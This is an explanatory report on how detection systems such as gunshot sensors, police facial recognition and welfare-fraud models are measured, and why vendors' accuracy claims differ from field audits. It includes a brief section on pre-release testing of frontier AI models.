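# Detection systems in use: field audits compared with vendors' accuracy claims

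## What does it mean to say that a detector is 97 percent accurate?

A detector raises an alert when it classifies something as a target, such as a gunshot, a face on a police watchlist, a fraudulent benefit claim or a post that breaks a platform's rules. Police forces, welfare agencies and online platforms use detectors. The vendor (the company that sells the detector, or the agency or platform that built its own) usually publishes an accuracy figure. Outsiders who check the same detector in use often find a much lower one.

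ShotSpotter, which the American company SoundThinking sells to police departments, uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire and alert the police. Its website advertises "a 97% accuracy rate", and Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, supports that figure. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) found that police records showed a confirmed shooting for only 13 percent of the city's alerts from June 2023. In December 2026, Buchanan's *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* reported that Phoenix had renewed its contract and that there is limited data to show the technology is effective.

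Nobody need have miscounted for both percentages to be right, because "accurate" can be a share of several different totals.

### The four outcomes

Each case a detector examines either is a real target or is not, and the detector either raises an alert or does not. An alert on a real target is a true positive (TP), and an alert on anything else is a false positive (FP). No alert on a real target is a false negative (FN), or miss, and no alert on anything else is a true negative (TN). The usual measures are all ratios calculated from these four counts.

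| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | share of all cases the detector gets right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of real targets that trigger an alert |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of non-targets that trigger an alert |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of alerts that are right |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | share of all cases that are real targets |

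Recall and precision have the same numerator, and people easily confuse them. "95 percent of gunshots trigger an alert" (recall) sounds much like "95 percent of alerts are gunshots" (precision). Recall matters to someone who has been shot and needs the police to come, while precision matters to the officers who respond to an alert and to anyone there when they arrive.

Suppose microphones pick up 10,000 loud bangs, of which 100 are gunshots and the rest are fireworks, backfiring engines and slamming doors. The detector has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent.

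| | Gunshot | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 bangs, so it is 95 percent accurate. But only 95 of its 590 alerts are correct, a precision of 16 percent. Precision is this low even though the detector is working properly, because 5 percent of the 9,900 harmless bangs is 495 false alerts, far more than the 95 correct ones. An unplugged detector, which never raises an alert, would be 99 percent accurate because it would be right about all 9,900 harmless bangs.

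### Rare targets

The base rate drives this result. Precision follows from the other measures by Bayes' theorem:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If half of the bangs were gunshots, the same detector would have a precision of 95 percent. At a base rate of 10 percent, its precision would be 68 percent, and at one in a thousand, just under 2 percent. Its accuracy would be 95 percent in all three cases, because it misclassifies one in twenty gunshots and one in twenty other bangs.

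This matters for reading test results, because researchers often test a detector on roughly equal numbers of targets and non-targets. In *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization*, Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini (2026) describe a low-cost system meant to catch poachers in wildlife reserves. They tested its recognition of gunshots on 138 gunshots and 140 other sounds. It identified 113 of the gunshots and correctly rejected 123 of the other sounds, for an accuracy of 84.9 percent, a recall of 81.9 percent and a precision of 86.9 percent. That precision is correct for a setting where about half the loud sounds are gunshots. In a reserve where one loud sound in a hundred is a gunshot, the same error rates would raise accuracy slightly, to about 88 percent, but reduce precision to about 6 percent.

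Weather forecasters argued over how to measure accuracy in the nineteenth century. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would occur in a given district over the following hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) tabulates the four outcomes: 28 tornadoes that Finley forecast, 72 forecast tornadoes that did not occur, 23 tornadoes that he did not forecast, and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Overall, 96.6 percent of the forecasts were correct. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed to a "serious fallacy" in this method of scoring. Forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have scored 98.2 percent.

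Gilbert and others then looked for a fairer single number. One of Gilbert's proposals was to leave out the true negatives and divide the correct tornado forecasts by all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or seen. Finley scores 0.23 on this measure. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure equivalent to recall minus the false positive rate, on which Finley scores 0.52 and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores 0. Both measures improve on accuracy, but they can rank detectors differently. The loud-bangs detector scores 0.90 on Peirce's measure, far better than Finley, but 0.16 on Gilbert's, which is worse. Peirce's measure does not depend on the base rate and Gilbert's does, so the choice between them depends on whether the question is about the instrument or its alerts.

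Finley's table also shows that "false alarm rate" could mean two different things in ordinary speech. Of the 100 tornado forecasts, 72 percent were false. Of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, 2.6 percent had a tornado forecast. When ShotSpotter writes that its 97 percent includes "a 0.5% false positive rate", a reader has to find out what the 0.5 percent is a share of before comparing it with anything.

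Accuracy is also harder to measure outside the laboratory, where there is no fixed list of 10,000 bangs. To count true negatives, someone has to decide what a case is, such as every sound above a certain loudness or every second of audio. The choice can change the result enormously. If the loud bangs in the example occurred over one year and each second counted as a case, the same 495 false alerts would give a false positive rate below 0.002 percent, and accuracy would round to 100 percent. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws its examples from automated driving, lists this problem, an undefined "exposure opportunity", among the ways evaluations of deployed AI fail. Precision avoids the problem because its formula contains no true negatives.

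### The threshold

Most detectors compute a score for each case and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold that somebody has to choose. *Automatic Detection Of Noise Events at Shooting Range Using Machine Learning* (2021) describes a model that turns a stream of audio into a changing probability that a noise event is under way, with a threshold that turns the probability into a detection. The best version had a precision of 95.5 percent and a recall of 69.6 percent, which means it was seldom wrong when it reported an event but missed about three events in ten. A lower threshold would generally catch more events but also produce more false detections.

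The table below shows how the loud-bangs detector's results change when an operator moves only the threshold. The middle row is the setting already described. The other rows are invented but typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 20% | 99 | 1,980 | 5% | 80.2% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 95.0% |
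| High | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% | 98.8% |
| So high that no alert is ever raised | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | none | 99.0% |

A vendor could truthfully claim that this detector catches 99 percent of gunshots and that only 1 percent of other sounds set it off, but no customer would get both at once, because the two figures come from different thresholds. Recall is therefore of little use without the false positive rate at the same threshold, and vice versa. Accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing a threshold, since in this table it rises steadily as the detector misses more gunshots.

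Engineers often plot a curve of recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Recall can rise because the detector has improved, which gives it a better curve, or because someone has changed the threshold, which only moves it to another point on the same curve. Outsiders can easily confuse the two. During the 1990s, American tornado warnings covered a growing share of tornadoes, with a small increase in false alarms. Glahn (2005), commenting on an analysis by the meteorologist Harold Brooks, reports Brooks's view that warning quality was roughly constant for most of that decade and that forecasters had mainly changed the threshold at which they issued a warning.

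The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but accuracy counts a missed target and a false alert equally. According to NOAA's *Our Stories*, a history page of the US weather agency, General William Hazen of the Signal Corps ended tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. He had in effect adopted the policy of never predicting a tornado, which scored 98.2 percent for accuracy.

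### The parts of a deployed detector

A detector in use is a system of equipment, software and people, and any part of it can introduce an error. Edgeworth Economics and the New York City Comptroller both describe how ShotSpotter's system works. Sensors, more than 2,000 in New York, capture loud, impulsive sounds. A central cloud service discards sounds that are clearly not gunfire and works out a location by comparing signals from several sensors. SoundThinking employees then listen to the recording, look at the waveform and either publish the incident as gunfire or dismiss it, ideally within 60 seconds of the shot. A published alert goes to the police department's operations division and to the phones of officers in the precinct. The last step is the department's rule for acting on alerts. In June 2023, the New York police sent officers to every one.

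SoundThinking names errors by the stage at which they occur. It calls a shooting "missed" when no sensor detects it, and a "false negative" when the sensors detect it but the software or a reviewer classes it as something else. Both errors are the same to the person waiting for help, and both lower the recall of the whole system. A test that plays recordings to the software can reveal only false negatives.

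Losses at each stage compound. If the sensors pick up 95 percent of gunshots, the software passes 95 percent of those and the reviewers approve 95 percent of what remains, the whole system catches about 86 percent. Human review can also make the system more precise than its software alone. Suppose reviewers listen to the 590 alerts in the loud-bangs example, dismiss nine in ten of the false ones and wrongly dismiss one in twenty of the true ones. About 90 true and 50 false alerts then reach the police, so precision rises from 16 to roughly 65 percent while recall falls from 95 to 90 percent. In this example, figures for the software alone would understate the system's precision and overstate its recall.

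The anti-poaching system's accuracy figures differ widely depending on which links are tested. Its first stage only detects sudden loud sounds. In a 60-second recording with 32 such sounds, it found them all and raised one false alarm, which Wang and colleagues report as an accuracy of about 96.9 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore applies only to detecting loud sounds. The complete recognition chain, which also has to decide whether the sound was a gun, scored 84.9 percent. Even that figure leaves out much of what a reserve would depend on. The field experiments used a loudspeaker playing recordings instead of a gun, and no ranger had to decide whether to set out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and left live fire for later work.

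### Tests of frontier AI before release

The same questions arise for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Before releasing such a model, its developer, sometimes with a government institute, runs tests called a pre-deployment evaluation. People use the results to predict how the model will behave in use. Testers may give the model exam questions or software tasks in a simulated office, or try to get its help with a cyberattack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments rely partly on these evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releases. They also describe an "evaluation gap" between performance in such tests and in the real world.

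Most of these tests measure what a model can do or tends to do, which is broader than detection, but some have the structure of a detection problem. A model that refuses harmful requests has to tell them apart from harmless ones. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on its tests of the model) gives both how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. The first rate resembles recall, and the second resembles a false positive rate. Neither is the share of refusals that were justified, which also depends on the share of requests in actual use that are harmful.

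Anthropic made a similar choice of threshold for Claude Fable 5.1. Citing the model's greater ability in cybersecurity, it chose "a wider safety margin" for the classifiers that screen for misuse, and accepted that they would continue to block some benign requests. A model, like a gunshot sensor, is also used as part of a larger system. The Opus 5 tests found that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's conversation, made the model handle harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat service than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A score from one setup therefore does not apply to the other.

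## How do auditors learn whether an alert was right?

Calculating recall or precision requires ground truth, a record of what happened in each case. Laboratory testers have this record because they made or labeled the recordings themselves, but there is usually none for alerts on a street. If officers answer a gunshot alert and find no casings, victim or witness, the noise may have been a firework, or someone may have fired a gun and driven away. Mansfield and Wayman (2002) warn in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* that once a system for recognizing people is in operation, it is hard to establish even who was in front of the sensor.

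Auditors therefore rely on substitutes, which can also be wrong. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) counts a flag as correct if an employee then refuses the payment, but that employee can be wrong. Essex Police calls a face match a "confirmed true alert" only after officers have stopped the person and checked their identity, so a correct alert on someone who disappears into the crowd stays unconfirmed.

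### When auditors check only the alerts

Investigators usually follow up only on alerts. This causes a distortion called verification bias, which medical researchers know well. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above a cutoff, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

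In the loud-bangs example, police who investigated all 590 alerts perfectly would find 95 gunshots. They would calculate the precision correctly, at 16 percent, but would never learn of the five gunshots that raised no alert. Anyone who calculated recall from their files would therefore get 100 percent instead of 95 percent.

Suppose police also investigated one in five of the bangs that raised no alert. They would typically find one of the five missed gunshots and 1,881 harmless noises. If they counted only the investigated cases, they would calculate a recall of 99 percent instead of the true 95 percent, and a false positive rate of 21 percent instead of 5 percent. So verification bias makes a detector look better at catching targets and worse at ignoring everything else, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* also explains.

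If police had picked that one in five at random, an auditor could correct the figures by counting each of those cases five times. But the correction would depend on a single missed gunshot. By chance, police could have found none, which would make the corrected recall 100 percent, or two, which would make it 90 percent. In the PSA paper's simulations, the standard corrections were inadequate because there were too few known misses.

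Verification bias is common even where researchers are trained to look for it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes the same problem in two studies of police drug checks. Researchers ran toxicology tests only on people who had already failed the officers' check, so nobody could count the drug users who had passed it.

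Essex Police reported one false match in more than 383,000 match attempts by its live facial recognition system, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. That figure leaves out wanted people who walked past unrecognized. In a staged trial in Chelmsford, the system recognized only about half of the people on its watchlist.

### Audit designs

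Auditors have several ways around the missing ground truth, and each leaves a different gap.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged trial | Puts known targets in front of a working detector | Recall | Precision in normal use |
| Audit of operating records | Looks up what investigators found after each alert | Confirmed share | Misses, and the truth about unresolved alerts |
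| Comparison with a random sample | Compares findings for flagged and randomly chosen cases | Whether flags beat chance | Number of misses, unless the sample is large |
| Probing from outside | Submits test items with known answers | Recall and false positive rate on those items | Performance on the real mix of cases |
| Before-and-after study | Compares outcomes with and without the detector | Effect of using it | Whether individual alerts were right |

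British police use staged trials for facial recognition. To calculate recall, a force has to know how many times people on its watchlist passed the camera, including passes that triggered no alert. It cannot count wanted people it failed to notice, so it uses its own staff. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) states that recall "can only be generated by 'seeding' known subjects" into a Blue Watchlist. The College's *Terminology* explains that officers and staff on this list join the crowd walking past the camera during a deployment. Testers then divide the number of correct alerts by the number of passes. The College also warns forces and vendors against concentrating on recall, because raising it can produce more false alerts than officers can manage.

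London's Metropolitan Police also uses a small version of the method in ordinary deployments, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. The force puts an officer working nearby on a "blue list" to check that the system is still running properly. This is enough to reveal a breakdown, but one officer's face is far too small a sample to estimate recall.

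The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage from a much larger trial to test the software that Essex Police uses. In the summer of 2022, 401 people from extras agencies and the police cadets walked through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Most made ten walks, and each wore a barcoded badge that recorded every walk, 3,988 in all.

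The laboratory later ran the video through the Corsight software. To measure recall, it put the volunteers' photographs on a watchlist with about 180,000 police custody images. To measure false alerts, it removed the volunteers' photographs, so any alert on a volunteer had to be wrong. It discarded alerts on members of the public because it had no record of who they were.

The volunteers were easier to recognize than many wanted people would be. Organizers asked them not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera, the weather was bright, and their watchlist photographs were taken the same day. A wanted person may have an old photograph on file and a reason to look away. The Metropolitan Police's ten trials between 2016 and 2019 avoided this weakness because, as the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* points out, they searched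 for people the police really wanted. But nobody knows how many of those people walked past. A staged trial also cannot measure the precision of everyday alerts, because the testers decide how many targets are in the crowd.

An audit of operating records covers everyday alerts. The New York City Comptroller's figure of 13 percent for ShotSpotter came from such an audit. *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) reports that an independent review of the Metropolitan Police trials could confirm 8 of 42 matches as correct. Neither figure is a precision, because some unconfirmed alerts may have been right. An auditor can set limits on precision by counting the unresolved alerts first as all wrong and then as all right, though the limits may be far apart.

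Comparing alerts with another source of reports helps a little. In Kansas City, according to Policing Insight, police were 15 percent more likely to class an incident as "unfounded" in the area with ShotSpotter than when it came from a 911 call. Police have trouble confirming both kinds of report, so the difference might reflect false alerts, or it might arise because people are more likely to call about shootings that leave evidence. The researchers lacked the data to determine the cause.

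Even when everyone accepts an algorithm's precision, it can be hard to judge without knowing how common fraud is. Fortune's *Denmark renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports Amnesty International's finding that 90 percent of the cases opened because of one Danish welfare algorithm were not fraud. That algorithm would be ten times better than random selection if 1 percent of all recipients were committing the kind of fraud it looks for, but no better than random selection if 10 percent were. Finding the actual rate requires investigating a random sample of recipients.

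DWP tests its model by sending staff a mixture of requests that the model flagged and requests from a random control group, without telling them which are which. An employee who knew that a computer had flagged a request might look harder for a reason to refuse it. By this test, the model was around three times more effective than random selection at finding fraud risk in 2024–25.

That ratio does not reveal how much fraud the model misses. It would be the same if staff refused 3 percent of flagged requests and 1 percent of random ones, or 60 and 20 percent. Where the random sample represents all cases, a simple formula connects the ratio to recall:

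recall = (precision / base rate) × share of all cases flagged

A model that was three times better than chance and flagged 2 percent of requests would catch only 6 percent of the fraud. The share of requests for these advances that are fraudulent is uncertain. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to members of parliament from the department's most senior official, acknowledges that the department has no formal program of random enquiries to measure it exactly. The department infers from wider statistics that fraud in 2024–25 was between £0 and £60 million, out of about £0.8 billion in advances.

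Probing does not require the vendor's records. An auditor might send a platform 100 posts that clearly break its rules and 100 harmless ones, then count how many of each it removes. Auditors can probe a gunshot detector the same way, by playing recorded gunshots near a microphone. The results apply only to the items chosen, which may be easier or harder than real ones, and because the auditor chose an even mix of good and bad posts, the test does not measure precision on the platform. Probing is less useful for fraud scores. An auditor can feed a model invented benefit claimants to see whether changing their nationality raises the score, but an invented person is neither honest nor dishonest, so there is no right answer to compare the score with.

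A before-and-after study tests whether the detector changed outcomes people care about. The better ones also follow similar places without the detector, since crime may rise or fall everywhere. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) evaluated ShotSpotter in Kansas City and Chicago. According to Policing Insight, the system did not increase the share of shootings that police solved in either city. This matters to a city deciding whether to pay for the system, but it does not show that the alerts were wrong, because police could receive an accurate alert and still arrive after everyone had left.

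### How large a test has to be

Vendors sometimes report that a detector made no errors. At 95 percent confidence, zero errors in *n* independent trials is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3/*n*. This is because, if each trial has a probability *p* of an error, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon whose first 100 patients all avoid a complication can rule out a risk much above 3 percent, but not a risk of 2 percent.

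Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement of zero false matches in 353,000 face scans. If the scans were independent, the false positive rate could be as high as about 1 in 118,000, which is still very low. But people who regularly walk through the same town center may be counted many times. Like the earlier record of one false match, the announcement gives no information about misses.

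Repeated trials on one person are not independent, because whatever makes a face easy to confuse with someone else's is still there on the next walk. Mansfield and Wayman warn that ten attempts by each of 100 people give less certainty than one attempt by each of 1,000. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, at a threshold of 55, the software raised seven false alerts in 3,988 walks, all involving just three people. The laboratory's breakdown by ethnicity and gender implies that one woman caused five of them in her ten walks.

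At a threshold of 63 there were no false alerts. If all 3,988 walks are treated as independent, the 3/*n* rule gives a maximum false positive rate of 0.075 percent. If ten walks by one person provide no more information than one walk, *n* is 401, the number of volunteers, and the maximum is 0.75 percent. To account for this, the laboratory calculated a separate rate for each volunteer and based its margins of error on the variation between volunteers. At a threshold of 55, its standard error for the false positive rate is about twice what it would be if the walks were independent.

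Measuring a low error rate takes more trials than ruling out a high one. Under the "Rule of 30" that Mansfield and Wayman recommend, a tester needs to see at least 30 errors to be 90 percent confident that the true error rate is within 30 percent of the measured one. The College of Policing suggests that false alerts should affect no more than 1 in 1,000 people who pass the camera. Measuring that rate with this precision would take about 30,000 independent passes.

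Misses of rare targets are even harder to find with random checks. In the loud-bangs example, only 5 of the 9,410 bangs that raised no alert were gunshots. An auditor would have to investigate about 56,000 such bangs to find 30 misses. Seeding takes much less work because every trial involves a target.

Adding trials to a test eventually stops helping because, as Mansfield and Wayman note, errors from an unrepresentative place or group of volunteers come to exceed those from having too few trials. In the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation, recall at a threshold of 55 ranged from 84 percent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 percent on another in Piccadilly Circus. More trials on the Oxford Street day would have measured that day's recall more precisely, but would not have better predicted recall in Piccadilly Circus.

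### Who pays, and who sees the data

SoundThinking paid Edgeworth Economics to audit ShotSpotter. The New York City Comptroller, by contrast, is a public auditor and used police records. A paid auditor can still be right, but the client may influence which data the auditor uses and when anyone else sees the result.

Independent tests can also reach a buyer through the vendor. Essex Police (2026) cites two sets of results from US government testing of Corsight's algorithm, which the supplier provided during procurement. The force later commissioned the University of Cambridge study that found recall of about half. The researchers worked between January and June 2025, and the force published their report around March 2026. In between, the force paused deployments, discussed the findings with the vendor and waited for the National Physical Laboratory's study, according to its *Live Facial Recognition*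 (2026). Its summary for the public stated that both studies showed the algorithm "performs at a high level". Because the force had commissioned the Cambridge study, it had months to prepare an explanation before the public saw the unflattering result.

National policing bodies commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's study, and the test data came from the Metropolitan Police. Canmetin and colleagues object that the laboratory's earlier evaluation, which used the same dataset, had too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12, although the police use the technology in places where children are present. Even an impartial analysis produces no results for people missing from the dataset.

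Auditors with no client often have trouble getting data. Two University of Essex academics studied the Metropolitan Police trials because the force gave them "unprecedented access", according to the university's *Report on the police use of facial recognition technology identifies significant concerns*. Journalists investigating Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model used a public records request instead. The city gave them several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Lighthouse Reports, one of the news organizations involved, then published the code and data behind its analysis so that others could check it.

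Official auditors do not always make their own measurements. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* repeats the threefold improvement over random selection and attributes it to DWP. The NAO and DWP figures are therefore the same measurement, made by the department that runs the model.

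## How accurate is gunshot detection in city streets?

SoundThinking claims 97 percent accuracy for ShotSpotter, while the figure from New York's audit is 13 percent. They differ mainly because police cannot establish what caused most alerts. SoundThinking counts those alerts as correct unless a customer complains, and its critics count them as wrong, but neither has measured how many were gunshots.

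### From a sound to an alert

A gunshot reaches nearby sensors before distant ones. Sound travels about 340 meters a second, so a sensor 34 meters farther away picks up the shot a tenth of a second later. ShotSpotter's software calculates the gun's position from these differences. Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, who all worked for the company, explain the method in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021). The company typically installs 2 to 12 sensors per square kilometer on rooftops and utility poles. Finding a position on a flat map takes at least three sensors. Extra sensors help the software discard echoes, because the echoes that different sensors pick up do not fit a single source.

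A sound's location isn't enough to identify it as a gunshot, so the system takes two seconds of audio from each of the two closest sensors and turns it into an image. The image combines the waveform, the sound's frequencies and details such as how many sensors responded and whether there were other recent incidents nearby. A classifier trained on field recordings that human reviewers had labeled then labels the image. Calhoun and colleagues expect some of the reviewers' labels to be wrong, because the vast majority of cases lack ground truth such as shell casings or video.

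The classifier has therefore learned to imitate human reviewers. If reviewers tend to mistake a certain firework for a gun, the classifier will probably make the same mistake, so agreement between the two is only weak evidence that an alert is correct. The system also combines the results from the two sensors to minimize missed gunshots, which generally increases false alerts.

A reviewer at SoundThinking makes the final decision. According to the New York City Comptroller, alerts in June 2023 reached the New York Police Department (NYPD) an average of 43 seconds after the sound. Dispatching officers took another 50 seconds, and the officers arrived three minutes later.

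### How the vendor counts errors

When Detroit's city council was deciding on a contract, a ShotSpotter executive told Michigan Public (2022) that the system correctly detects gunfire with 97 percent accuracy. The company's method measures neither the share of gunshots that trigger an alert nor the share of alerts that are gunshots, though a council member could reasonably have taken the figure to mean either.

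*Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), by Edgeworth Analytics, a sister company of Edgeworth Economics, describes how ShotSpotter's errors are counted. A police department that suspects an error reports it to ShotSpotter, whose staff review the incident. They may conclude that there was no gunfire, that the system dismissed or failed to detect a real shot, or that it placed a shot more than 25 meters from its true location. They may also reject the report, for example because the gun was fired indoors. Any alert that nobody reports counts as correct.

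From 2019 to 2021 the company sent out 672,496 alerts, and Edgeworth calculated an accuracy of 97.69 percent. Customers reported that there was no gunfire in about 2,400 of the alerts, or 0.36 percent. The advertised "false positive rate" of 0.5 percent therefore appears to be the share of alerts that were false, rather than the share of harmless sounds that triggered an alert.

Edgeworth checked the company's arithmetic by comparing a sample of monthly customer scorecards with the underlying data and recalculating the totals, which matched. It also considered whether some customers might rarely report errors. Leaving out the tenth of customers who reported least lowered the 2021 accuracy figure from 97.79 to 97.26 percent. In a separate test, Edgeworth assumed that these customers had reported as often as the customer at the tenth percentile and that every additional report was a real error.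 Accuracy again fell by less than one percentage point.

These tests compare customers with one another, so they cannot reveal a reporting habit that all customers share. If every department reported only one in twenty of its false alerts, the figures would look just as consistent, but the true share of false alerts would be about 7 percent instead of 0.36 percent. One possible sign of underreporting is that in June 2023 the NYPD classed 5 percent of its alerts as unfounded, ten times the advertised rate, meaning that officers attributed the noise to something like firecrackers.

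Missed shots are even less likely to be counted, because a police department can report a miss only if it learns of the shooting another way, usually from a 911 call. Edgeworth's report cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 88 percent of gunshot incidents go unreported to police. If that is right, most shots that the sensors miss are never recorded.

The estimate is uncertain because the Brookings researchers used ShotSpotter data, in which any false alerts would look like unreported gunfire. Figures from Detroit conflict sharply. SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit’s Gunshot Detection Debate* puts the share of gunfire there that produces no 911 call at about 90 percent. But the city's police chief reported in the Detroit Free Press' *Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy* (2026) that only 24.5 percent of alerts in 2025 had no corresponding call. If 90 percent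 of gunfire went unreported and the alerts were right, most alerts should have had no call.

Software specialists Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argue in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* that customer complaints cannot replace controlled testing. They want testers to fire guns and make other loud noises at known places in realistic surroundings, then count how many gunshots the system misses and how many other noises it reports as gunshots.

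### New York's contract measure

New York's contract has its own performance measure. Since March 2022 it has required ShotSpotter to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the coverage area and locate it within 25 meters, leaving out guns with silencers and small-caliber weapons. The parties calculate performance each month as follows:

performance = published / (published + missed + false negatives)

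"Published" is the number of alerts sent to the police, and the other two terms together count the known shootings that produced no alert. The formula resembles the one for recall, but published alerts include false ones, which raise the score.

In January 2022 ShotSpotter published 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2. Its score was 102 / 122, or 84 percent, below the target. Another 100 alerts, all of them false, would have raised the score to 202 / 222, or 91 percent, enough to meet the target.

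The contract measure equals recall, the share of actual gunfire incidents that the system detects, only if every alert is correct and police learn of every miss. In the table, the number of known misses stays at 20, and only the share of the 102 alerts that were real gunfire varies.

| Alerts that were gunfire | Contract measure | Recall, counting known misses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84% | 84% |
| Half | 84% | 72% |
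| 13 percent | 84% | 40% |

Even these recall figures are too high if police did not learn of some missed shots. If police learned of only one in five missed shots, the system would have missed 100, and its recall would have been about 50 percent even if every alert was correct.

The company owes the city a credit worth two weeks of a borough's fees if the score there falls below 90 percent for at least two months of a quarter. It owes nothing for false alerts, so it has a financial reason to publish doubtful sounds as alerts. The Comptroller's audit does not show that reviewers did so deliberately.

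The measure can still reveal a problem with missed shots. In Manhattan, ShotSpotter fell below the target in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022, even though false alerts raised its score. The company blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and moved or replaced some sensors. From January to June 2023, it scored above 90 percent in all five boroughs.

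### The unresolved alerts

The Comptroller's auditors looked at what officers found after each alert. The NYPD counts a shooting as confirmed if there is physical evidence, video, a victim, a witness, an immediate arrest or a 911 call reporting it. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 and classed 47 as unfounded. They could not determine what happened in the other 771.

Precision was 13 percent (122 / 940) if all 771 alerts were false and 95 percent (893 / 940) if all were gunfire. These limits assume that officers classified the other alerts correctly, which is uncertain because 911 callers can also mistake fireworks for gunfire.

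Brad Lander, then New York City Comptroller, used the lower limit when he told CBS News that being wrong 87 percent of the time deserved an F. His office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) repeats the claim, and in it Lander blames car backfires and other loud noises for nearly 87 percent of alerts. His auditors had found that police attributed only 5 percent to such causes. SoundThinking's figure is near the upper limit because the company counts an unresolved alert as correct unless a customer disputes it.

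In a letter to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) argued that a lack of evidence does not show that no shooting occurred. Revolvers do not eject casings, casings from a gun fired inside a car may stay there, and some shooters pick them up. Witnesses may refuse to talk, and officers often cannot get footage from private cameras at night. The company attached recordings from unconfirmed alerts that it described as obvious gunfire. The recordings could show that some unconfirmed alerts were correct, but a few examples chosen by the vendor are weak evidence about the hundreds of others.

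The NYPD made similar objections and added that later investigation might confirm more shootings. The auditors could not check this because the department does not track those later confirmations. The department also rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of the system's performance, because it values the system for faster responses and more precise locations.

How often police find evidence of real gunfire is the crux of this dispute. If all the confirmed alerts are right, then:

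precision = confirmed share / share of real gunfire detected by the system that police can confirm

A confirmed share of 13 percent would mean a precision of 26 percent if officers could confirm half of real shootings, or 52 percent if they could confirm a quarter. For precision to reach the upper limit of 95 percent, officers would have to confirm only about one real shooting in seven. A rate that low may be possible for shots fired into the air at night, but neither the vendor nor the auditors measured the confirmation rate. The police could estimate it by counting how often officers found casings or witnesses at shootings recorded on camera, without treating the video itself as confirmation.

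### Longer records from New York and Chicago

June 2023 was a typical month. Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender organization, obtained the NYPD's tracking spreadsheet for March 2015 to August 2024. Officers had confirmed 16.57 percent of 75,266 alerts and recovered a gun in fewer than 0.9 percent of cases. The spreadsheet marks more than 62,000 alerts "FALSE", but the label only means unconfirmed, so this is not a count of false alerts.

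BDS points out that confirmation rates are also low in other cities, and argues that this undermines the company's attempts to blame the police response. But casings are hard to find in every city, so similarly low rates would be likely even if many alerts were right.

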